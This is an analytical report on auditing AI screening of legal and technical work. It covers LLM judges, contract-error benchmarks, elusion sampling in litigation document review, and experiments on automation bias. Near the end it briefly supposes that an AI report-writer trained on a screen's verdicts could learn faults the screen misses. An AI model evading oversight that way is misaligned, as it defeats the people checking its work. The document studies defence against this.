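The paper concludes that the cleared answers don't need human review. But nearly all the answers were factually right before screening, so even a useless screen would have produced high ratings. In the reference data for Robin AI's contracts, lawyers tagged 2,144 points: 901 correct, 362 irrelevant, 857 missing and 24 incorrect. Applying LeMAJ's correctness formula to all these points gives 901 ÷ 925, or 0.97.

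Suppose that 22 of the 870 answers were completely wrong and the rest completely right. A useless screen that cleared 270 answers at random would let through about seven wrong ones, and the average correctness of the cleared answers would be 0.97. A perfect screen would let through no wrong answers and have an average of 1, a difference of less than 0.03.

The reported ratings for the nine contract types average 0.99 when weighted by the number of cleared answers. That may reflect some ability to pick out sound answers, but showing how much would also require the lawyers' average rating for flagged answers. The LegalBench results are more encouraging, because LeMAJ's tags matched the lawyers' tags 72% to 78% of the time for cleared answers and about 50% for flagged ones. The model therefore seems to clear answers that are easier to judge.

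An average also doesn't show how serious individual errors are. If the LegalBench rating of 0.96 comes from the five-step scale, the 51 cleared answers fell about two points short of a perfect total. Two answers could have been completely wrong, or eight could have been "mostly correct". A legal team might accept eight minor flaws, but two completely wrong answers could seriously harm its client.

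Another weakness of the correctness threshold is that it works only if the model tags some points as incorrect. Without extra training, Anthropic's small Haiku model produced 1,851 points and tagged none as incorrect, so it would have given every answer full marks for correctness. After training on lawyers' tags, it matched the lawyers on 82% of points but still tagged none as incorrect. When the researchers added artificial errors to the training data, it tagged 23 points as incorrect, close to the lawyers' 24, but its overall match fell to 81%. A team that chose the model with the best overall match would therefore have chosen one that tagged no points as incorrect. The larger Sonnet model tagged 41 points as incorrect, but the totals don't show how many of the lawyers' 24 were among them.

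Omissions were about 36 times as common as factual errors, and some answers with omissions pass the relevance threshold even when the model has found what is missing. An answer with four correct points and two missing ones scores 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80, which passes. Flagging any answer with a missing point would be safer but would clear fewer answers. Of the 212 tagging errors that the researchers analysed, 90 occurred because the model was too lenient about missing detail, and 41 were points in the answer that it left out of its evaluation.

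The paper should have reported how many answers had a serious fault and how many of those the model cleared. LeMAJ flagged 600 of Robin AI's 870 answers, so flagging 600 at random would have caught about 69% of the faulty ones. LeMAJ improves on chance only by as much as its sensitivity exceeds 69%. The elusion rate, the share of cleared answers with a serious fault, also needs a margin of error. Even if lawyers had found no serious fault in the 51 cleared LegalBench answers, the true rate could have been as high as about 6%.

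The researchers already had material for a better triage test. Few of the LegalBench answers were wrong, so for the comparison with lawyers' scores they added 20 manually written answers that were wrong or partly wrong. The triage test covers only 150 answers, which suggests that it left out these 20. If LeMAJ had flagged all 20, the researchers could have been 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of such errors.

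### How much time triage would save

The paper reports savings of up to 50% on Robin AI's contracts and up to 30% on LegalBench. The 50% figure applies only to non-disclosure agreements, where LeMAJ cleared 46 of 100 answers. Across all nine contract types, the estimated review time falls 31%, from 107 hours to about 74. For limited partnership agreements, it falls only from 15 hours to about 13.

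The "proportion to review" row in the paper's table of hours has a misleading label. It lists 30% for leases, but 70 of the 100 lease answers still needed review, so the row must show the share that LeMAJ cleared. The 40% listed for shareholders' agreements is too high, since LeMAJ cleared 25 of 80 answers (31%) and the estimated time falls by 24%. The LegalBench figure is too low, since the hours in the table imply a saving of 34%.

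All these savings are projections. On LegalBench, the researchers multiplied the time for a full review by the share of answers left to read, which assumes that cleared and flagged answers take equally long to review. Cleared answers may be shorter and simpler, which would make the real saving smaller.

The projections also omit the time needed to audit what the model cleared. If lawyers read a random tenth of the 270 cleared answers, the overall saving would fall only from 31% to 28%. But finding no faults in those 27 answers would show only that the elusion rate is below about 11%. Lowering that limit to about 1% would require lawyers to check all 270 and find no faults. A team could collect a sample that large over ten batches, if the model and the type of contract stayed the same.

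### Finding faults in the contracts themselves

Detecting errors in a whole contract is harder for models than these triage results might suggest. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on "scrubbing", the final check of an agreement for errors and inconsistencies. Experienced lawyers prepared the test contracts, whose errors include misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. According to the paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, only one frontier model had an average recall above 0.60. In a version from August 2026, only one reached 0.75.

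These are macro averages, which normally give each category the same weight however many errors it contains. A model with an average of 0.60 could find 90% of incorrect references but only 30% of misused terms. A law firm would need the figure for each category to decide which kinds of error its lawyers should still look for themselves.

*Thomson* gives ContractScrub scores for several models, along with their scores on questions from the American bar exam.

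| Model | ContractScrub | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 95.9% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% | 90.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 77.3% |

A model can answer more than 90% of bar exam questions correctly and still miss more than a third of the errors in a contract, so legal knowledge is clearly not the main obstacle. Proofreading requires keeping track of definitions and references throughout a long document. Newer models will probably do better, and training can help. Thomson-1.0-Large scored 15 percentage points higher than the open model Thomson Reuters built it from. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, and four of ContractScrub's six authors also worked on Thomson, but the benchmark doesn't obviously favour the company, since three competing models scored higher.

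A simpler task is to find the clauses a lawyer needs to read. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 real contracts, using 41 standard questions such as when the contract takes effect and whether it grants a licence. Each model had to quote the relevant text or reply "no related clause". About 30% of the 4,128 contract-question pairs had a relevant clause.

The best F1 score was 0.64. GPT-4.1's F1 score and its F2 score, which gives more weight to recall, imply a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 60%. The test counted a partial quotation as a failure, which is too strict for triage because a partial quotation can still lead a lawyer to the right clause. The most dangerous failure for a screen is wrongly replying "no related clause", which GPT-4.1 did for only about 7% of the questions that had a related clause. The rate was between 1% and 7% for the four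 proprietary models but reached 31% for one of the open models.

A model can also keep its rate of wrong "no related clause" replies low by quoting too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 1%, but its scores imply that it quoted something for about half the questions that had no relevant clause, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1.

Liu and colleagues found that models did significantly worse on rare and long clauses. A good average score can therefore hide poor performance on unusual terms, which a lawyer may also be less likely to remember to check. A laboratory should expect the same pattern with its own checklist and test rare questions separately, even if it has to write extra examples.

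More reasoning didn't reliably improve detection. Liu and colleagues tested some open models with and without extended reasoning, and in most of them it reduced wrong "no related clause" replies but also lowered the F1 score. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas (2026) found that four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were better than GPT-4.1 at correcting invalid clauses but less precise at detecting them. Wardas recommends separating detection from correction so that a different model can do each.

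### Subtle discrepancies

Choudhury and colleagues tested subtler faults by having language models insert ten kinds of discrepancy into real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The discrepancies include ambiguous wording, omissions and inconsistent terms. Five kinds conflict with the law and five with another part of the contract. Three specialists in language processing checked a quarter of the alterations and accepted nearly 99% of those. Only one legal expert took part, to confirm that the categories were realistic.

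In the simplest task, a model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a document contained any discrepancy. On one of the two sets of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92% for most kinds of discrepancy. But its precision was about 49% and its accuracy about 48%, which together imply that it also answered "yes" for roughly 95% of the unaltered contracts. Its high recall is not useful for triage because it flagged nearly every contract. GPT-4o-mini seems to have flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones.

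Some of those apparent false alarms may have been right. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports a finding by Spellbook, which sells contract software and so benefits from a high figure. If the figure is anywhere near correct, asking whether a whole contract has any discrepancy isn't useful, because the answer is often "yes". Asking about each clause is more informative. In contracts of 100 clauses with independent errors, the same 60% would mean that less than 1% of clauses had an error.

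The models that Choudhury and colleagues tested are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. A more lasting concern is that faults written by a language model may differ from those that worry lawyers. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gives evidence of this from Japan. The researchers trained a model to spot problems planted in contract clauses, then tested it on 93 review tasks with checklists based on official commentary. The model found only 24% of the points on the checklists, which emphasise consequences for start-ups, such as the effect on a later merger or stock market listing.

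### Comparisons between models and lawyers

Several direct comparisons of models with lawyers come from companies that sell legal software. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), by researchers at one such company, Onit, found that models matched junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at identifying legal issues in contracts. Ivo, which sells a contract-review tool, had three judges score edited contracts without knowing who had produced them. Its tool averaged 4.52 and a human lawyer 4.56, on a scale of 1 to 10. These results justify independent tests, but an average quality score has the same flaw as LeMAJ's average for cleared answers, because one missed liability clause would barely change the score.

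*AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The study tested how well models explain the law, and the gap between bar exam and ContractScrub scores suggests that the result doesn't carry over to finding faults in a long agreement.

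Models can also assess legal work more leniently than human experts do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark papers written by other models for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It marked style and language much as the human examiners did, but it gave every paper a higher total and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners noted.

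## Litigation document review and the sampling of discarded documents

Few of the contract tests measured how many faults the models wrongly cleared. Lawyers who search for evidence before a trial have estimated the equivalent figure for more than a decade, and no other field has as much practice auditing the items a screen has cleared.

In the United States, Britain, Ireland and some other countries, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. The collections they have to search are often far too large to read. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one reviewer would need nine years without a day off to read a million documents.

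Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to extend people's judgments about some documents to the rest. In the original version, lawyers label a training set, the software scores every document, and people read down the ranking to a cutoff. In the newer version, active learning, the software re-ranks the unread documents as reviewers make decisions, and mostly shows them the highest-ranked ones next. Reviewers stop when they are finding few relevant documents. Generative tools need no labelled training set. The lawyer describes what counts as relevant, and a language model judges each document, giving reasons and quotations.

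A federal court in New York approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012. According to Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021), courts in Ireland, Britain and Australia have since approved it too, but lawyers still argue about what makes a TAR process reasonable.

Lawyers sample the discard pile because searchers are poor judges of how much they have found. O'Halloran and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%. Lawyers estimate the number missed by auditing a sample of the discard pile, called an elusion sample. Recall is then the number found divided by the sum of the number found and the estimated number missed.

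### One miss in eight at 1% elusion

In June 2026, Keeling, Mangum, Nelson and Reiss of the American law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. It compares a generative tool with active learning on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioids wasn't enough.

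An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either method's verdicts and judged 73 relevant. The first four rows of the table come from Keeling, in *Results Are In*, and the last row is derived from the others.

| | Generative tool | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |
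| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | About 64 | About 47 |

The generative tool missed about nine of the 73 relevant documents in the sample, or one in eight. Its elusion rate was only 1% because that rate is the share of relevant documents among the 780 or so sampled documents that the tool discarded. At the same rates, the discard pile for the whole collection would contain around 400 relevant documents.

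In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), a collection of University of Florida papers, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers against confusing the elusion rate with recall. In one of their examples, the elusion rate is 0.67% but recall is only 67%.

The generative tool had clearly higher recall in the Redgrave comparison. With 73 relevant documents, the 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 93% for the generative tool and 53% to 74% for active learning. The generative tool flagged about 100 more of the sampled documents and found 17 more relevant ones. Roughly one in six of its extra flags was therefore right, which is good given that only 7% of documents are relevant.

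Relativity, which sells both tools, has a commercial interest in the result. Keeling's summary appeared on its blog, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the full report to customers as an independent study. Neither page states who paid for the research. Cimplifi, which supplied the human reviewers, published its own account, *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). The reviewers worked under Redgrave's supervision but didn't know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently than usual. However, they were only one team, and another might have done better than 64%.

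### Relevant documents that people rejected

The active-learning software had reported a recall of 100% because the elusion sample from its discard pile contained no relevant documents. The researchers, quoted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, explain the gap between 100% and 64% by noting that the software sampled only documents it had discarded, while the losses came from documents that reviewers had opened and wrongly coded as not relevant. The software trains on reviewers' coding decisions, so a reviewer's mistake may also lead it to rank similar documents lower.

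ACEDS gives a hypothetical example of how large the effect can be. Lawyers reread a sample from each of three groups of documents and estimate how many in each group are relevant.

| Group | Documents | Relevant on rereading | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers coded relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Reviewers coded not relevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

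If the lawyers sample only the unread documents and trust every human decision, they estimate recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. If they use all three samples, the estimate falls to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. An error rate of 40% among rejected documents is very high, and Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, whose clients benefit from stricter audits. But the Redgrave comparison found a gap of similar size in a real review.

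A laboratory that audits only the sections its model cleared would make the same mistake. In the earlier example of 20,000 sections, the model flags 1,150, of which 160 are faulty. If the scientist recognises 90% of those, she confirms 144 and dismisses 16. A perfect audit of the cleared sections would find the model's 40 misses but not the 16 dismissed faults, so the laboratory would calculate overall detection as 144 out of 184, or 78%, when the true figure is 144 out of 200, or 72%.

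The 16 dismissed faults are also easier to find than the 40 misses, because faults are more than seven times as common among the 1,006 dismissed flags as in the cleared sections. A laboratory with a few hours for auditing should therefore have a second person reread some of the dismissed flags instead of spending all the time on cleared sections.

### One expert as the reference standard

The Redgrave figures depend on the judgment of a single expert. After his blind reading, the researchers showed him the generative tool's reasons and quotations for 151 documents that it had flagged and he had coded as not relevant. He changed ten to relevant. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline", and calculates that his blind reading had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. In Cameron's view, the tool's score of 88% therefore came from an expert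 who had found only about 88% of the relevant documents himself.

Cameron also objects that the researchers never tested whether the tool's reasoning could have persuaded the expert to change his mind about documents he had coded as relevant. No second expert judged the ten changes, so they may be corrections, or the expert may have given in to a fluent explanation. Keeling anticipates part of this objection by pointing out that the expert usually stood by his original decision, as he did for 135 of the 151 documents. That makes blanket deference unlikely, but it doesn't show that the ten changes were right.

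An incomplete reference standard distorts the recall figure less than Cameron's comparison suggests. Suppose that all ten changes were right and that the expert was equally likely to miss a relevant document whether or not the tool had flagged it. He would then have missed one or two more among the documents the tool cleared, and the tool's recall would still be 88%. The figure is too high only if the expert and the tool tend to miss the same documents. The second reading couldn't reveal these shared misses because it excluded every document that both had passed over. Ten shared misses in the sample of 1,000 would lower the tool's recall to about 80%.

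Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a fuller procedure, in which the reader first judges the sample blind, then sees the original verdicts, reconsiders every conflict, and logs each change. In the Redgrave comparison, this would have meant rereading only about nine more documents, those the expert had coded as relevant and the generative tool had cleared. A laboratory could add a second blind reader for a few of the documents that the first reader and the original review had both cleared.

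### A case study with full counts

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, a second study from Redgrave, tested the same generative tool on documents from a client's closed regulatory matter. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues selected 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files, and refined their instructions to the tool on batches of 50. The tool ran at the time on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the accuracy results are out of date. The final version, in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, is still valuable because it gives the number of relevant documents for each type of verdict.

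| Tool's verdict | Documents | Relevant, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error, no verdict | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

When only "relevant" verdicts counted as flags, recall was 83.9% and precision was 84.7%. Most of the 90 missed documents were in the borderline group. Flagging that group too raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. The tool gave no verdict for 16 documents, nine of which were relevant. A screen should send such failed checks to a person, because software that treated them as clearances would have missed those nine as well.

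In this sample, 35% of the documents were relevant. If 1% were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 9% without the borderline group and 3% with it.

The tool did well on emails and ordinary attachments but poorly where the answer wasn't in the text. It had no access to the dates in documents' metadata, so on an issue limited to 2023 it wrongly flagged 76 documents, many of them from other years, though it found all 17 relevant ones. It missed many relevant spreadsheets and charts. Checklists were a particular problem because the extracted text didn't show which boxes were ticked. The team tried 50 of the client's technical workpapers, which were full of templates and links to other files, and then abandoned the test on that group.

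The researchers had also excluded about 6% of documents in advance because they had too much text, too little, or none that was readable. The headline recall doesn't cover these documents, and a person would have to read them. Screening an AI agent's report may leave the same gaps if some of the evidence is in graphs, images or log files that the software doesn't pass to the model.

An earlier version of the paper gave a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. The final article doesn't explain the change, but the most likely cause is a stricter reference standard. In the final version, two lawyers who had led the original review recoded all 1,600 documents, with each document read by one of them. The results table has an unused row for documents "identified in conflict review", which suggests that the lawyers at first reread only the documents on which the tool and the original reviewers disagreed.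 Rereading only disagreements can't reveal relevant documents that both had missed, so it tends to inflate recall. If this explanation is right, the fuller check lowered the tool's measured performance by about five percentage points.

### Do readers judge discarded documents differently?

People who audit a discard pile usually know where the documents came from and often did the original review themselves. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that these auditors have an incentive to find few relevant documents, because each one lowers the recall of their own work. Consciously or not, they may apply a stricter definition of relevance than they did in the review.

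The main evidence comes from a comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues, which used 169,000 documents from a lawsuit of about $1 billion over the collapse of an Irish insurer. Ten barristers searched for documents on ten topics, using a leading commercial tool and one developed by Grossman and Cormack. For six topics, an independent reviewer then judged a sample without knowing how anyone had coded the documents. The sample included documents the barristers had accepted, documents they had rejected and documents neither tool had shown them. The researchers compared the results with those from elusion samples of the commercial tool's discard pile, which the barristers read first and an independent reviewer read again.

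The table gives the estimates of the commercial tool's recall.

| Topic | Blind mixed sample | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

For five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion samples gave estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample did. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should abandon the elusion test. Two of the five researchers, Grossman and Cormack, built the competing tool, which had the higher recall on every topic in the blind test.

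The table is stronger evidence for using a mixed sample than for the theory that readers are biased. Over these six topics, the average estimate was about 70% when the original reviewers read the elusion samples and 69% when an independent person read them, but 52% with the blind mixed sample. The main cause of the gap may be that an elusion sample leaves out the documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, as in the Redgrave comparison. However, the independent reader may also have known that the elusion samples came from the discard pile, so the study can't rule out an effect of that knowledge. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same discarded documents and tell only one group that they had been discarded.

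Individual elusion estimates were also unstable. When a different person read the same sample, the estimate fell from 91% to 40% on topic 9 and rose from 67% to 93% on topic 7. A few changed judgments can greatly alter an estimate when the sample contains only a handful of relevant documents.

Such changes are common even among trained readers. Harbison and colleagues gave pairs of barristers on the same project some of the same documents, and their agreement ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the review. In one four-person review, a barrister was still marking 97% of his 39th batch as relevant, while one colleague marked 15% and another 3%. All had received the same briefing, and the correct definition of relevance was still in his notes, but he had gradually adopted a broader one. Giving each pair 10% of their documents in common helped the project's managers notice when reviewers diverged.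 A laboratory could do the same with its audit sample, since a fault rate based on one reader's judgments may reflect that reader's standards more than the screen's performance.

### What courts require

Some American judges have agreed that wider samples are needed. ACEDS reports that courts in two large cases, one about sexual assaults on Uber passengers and the other about insulin prices, rejected plans to validate technology-assisted review (TAR) with an elusion sample alone. Both courts ordered samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those nobody had read.

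Generative tools are newer to the courts. Early in 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. On June 30, a magistrate judge in California ruled on a challenge to LinkedIn's use of Relativity's tool in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and applied the ordinary standard, under which a search must be reasonable and proportionate to the case.

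LinkedIn had used 25 search strings to narrow the collection before applying the tool. The plaintiffs asked the judge to forbid this and to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates and the number of reviewers. She refused both. The plaintiffs would have needed evidence of a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over to obtain the estimates, and the size of the collection wasn't enough.

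The ruling permits the method but does not establish how accurate it was. It also makes it hard for the other side to find a deficiency, because an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to discover one. Anyone who relies on another organisation's screen should therefore agree in advance which samples that organisation will draw and publish. An estimate based only on the documents the tool reviewed would also miss any relevant documents that the search strings had removed.

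### Applying the method to AI outputs

The sampling methods also work for AI-written reports with little change, because each checklist answer is a yes/no verdict that a person can check. The main difference is that lawyers usually audit one question, whether a document is relevant, while a laboratory's checklist may have six or more. Each question needs its own estimate, as with the different kinds of error in contracts, so reviewers may have to read several times as much.

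Cameron points out that the Redgrave comparison tested only yes/no labels, although lawyers also use generative tools to write summaries and chronologies, which have no simple answer key. He cites Grossman's warning that a citation can show that the tool looked at the right document without showing that it interpreted the document correctly. A scientist who reviews flags should likewise read the quoted passage and judge whether it supports the model's answer.

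The legal standard is also too lenient for some AI reports. Courts require a reasonable search, and lawyers widely accept one that finds 70% to 75% of the relevant documents. Missing the rest may be tolerable when several documents record the same events, but one invented result can invalidate a whole research report. Lawsuits also have an opposing side with a strong interest in finding what the search missed. A laboratory that audits its own AI system has no such opponent unless it appoints one.

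A sample of the documents in a lawsuit describes a fixed collection, but an AI system that writes reports can change in response to the review. If its developers train it on the screen's verdicts, or keep only the versions whose reports pass, it may start producing faults that the screen doesn't detect. The elusion rate could then rise while the number of flags falls, and this wouldn't show up in an earlier audit. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to keep the validation sample separate from any data used to train or tune the review tool. For AI reports, the laboratory should also avoid using audit results to train the system that writes the reports, and draw a new sample whenever that system changes.

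## Experiments on people who review with automated flags

The Irish litigation study left open whether people judge a document differently when they know that software has discarded it. Psychologists have run experiments on similar questions since the 1990s, first in aviation and later in medicine. They study commission errors (following wrong advice from an automated aid) and omission errors (overlooking what the aid didn't flag).

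Omission errors matter more for triage, but researchers have studied them less with language models. Most experiments with these models give people wrong advice and measure how often they follow it, so the best evidence on missing flags comes from older kinds of software.

### Missed events in simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on missing flags in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. This half knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

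The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the map or gauges on the same screen. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid was right about 88 events, and its help with those outweighed the errors it caused on the other 12.

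This corresponds to reading everything with flags shown, since the students could always see the map and gauges. In the laboratory example, complacency halved the scientist's catch rate in cleared sections, from 60% to 30%. The students' catch rate on unannounced events fell by about two-fifths, from 97% to 59%, so the example's invented figures are somewhat pessimistic.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still stopped watching closely enough to notice its omissions. Students who felt that the aid took over some of their responsibility missed more events, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions missed fewer.

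Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute such results to attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the one the aid monitors. The joystick task in the flight experiment never stopped, so looking at the gauges always drew attention away from it. They found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't remove it. A scientist who reviews AI reports between other jobs is probably more at risk of complacency than one who spends the afternoon only on reviewing.

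### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Specialists who read mammograms seem to make the same kind of error. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on an image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. The researchers had chosen the 30 sets that contained cancer so that the software was wrong on half of them. Nineteen other readers then judged the same 60 sets without the software.

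Readers using the software had significantly lower sensitivity than readers without it. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software failed to mark correctly, which suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the area was normal.

Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They ran the second study to explain unexpected results from the first, so the groups may have differed in skill, which weakens the comparison. The overall loss would probably be smaller in a clinic, where the software fails on far fewer than half of the cancers. But the effect on any one unmarked cancer could be worse there, since readers who rarely see the software fail have less reason to look for themselves.

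*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, accepts that missing prompts mislead radiologists in experiments, but cautions that these experiments don't establish how often or how badly this harms patients in routine practice.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss more problems when problems are rare, even without an automated aid. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up sooner, often before they had searched long enough to find one.

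A screen makes this worse for anyone who reads what it has cleared. In the laboratory's batch, one section in 100 is faulty before screening, but among the sections the model clears, only about one in 470 is. A scientist who audits the cleared sections may read for days without finding a fault, and her attention is likely to suffer even if she has no opinion about the model.

The size of the effect may differ for text. The volunteers glanced at each image for a few seconds, whereas a reader spends minutes on a section and has specific questions to answer. The low-prevalence effect also complicates the mammography result. Half of the sets in that test contained cancer, so the mammogram readers were probably more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

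### Wrong advice from a model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians make commission errors, meaning that they follow wrong advice, when they use a language model. The physicians could choose whether to use the model's advice. According to Amoei and colleagues, those who received wrong recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

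The comparison group received advice without errors, so the loss combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of good advice. Separating the two would require a group that received no advice. Experience gives limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time with correct suggestions and 20% to 46% of the time with wrong ones, depending on their experience.

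*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, published in November 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic aid becomes less accurate. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, though 38% were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, but had written its recommendations by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three.

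The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the aid would have done alone in the first block, and better than the aid but worse than people without it in the other three. The evidence for this comes from half of the participants, who classified each sound once before seeing the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks.

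Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed lower reliability. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though every recommendation in the last block was wrong. Participants in the group that answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with the aid began to doubt themselves instead of the aid.

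For triage, the most useful figure would be how often participants accepted a wrong "normal" verdict, because that is equivalent to a miss. The aid gave eight wrong "normal" verdicts and 12 wrong "abnormal" ones, but the paper reports a single accuracy figure for both. The researchers have published their data, so someone could calculate each rate.

The trial was small and artificial. A real system seldom goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings. This mismatch was meant as an extra warning that something was wrong, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the bad advice.

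People may struggle to learn that an automated aid is wrong even when they see clear evidence of it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive. The physicians saw how each patient responded but still had difficulty learning that the two groups were the same.

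### Passing checks on a coding agent's work

The closest thing to a test of missing flags with a language model is a study of people who oversee a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could submit it. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

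The agent's code was correct in two of each person's six tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect. A passed check was therefore much like a clearance from a screening model.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures that had a rating. Nearly everyone did something beyond running the required checks, but much of that work could not have revealed the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

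| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

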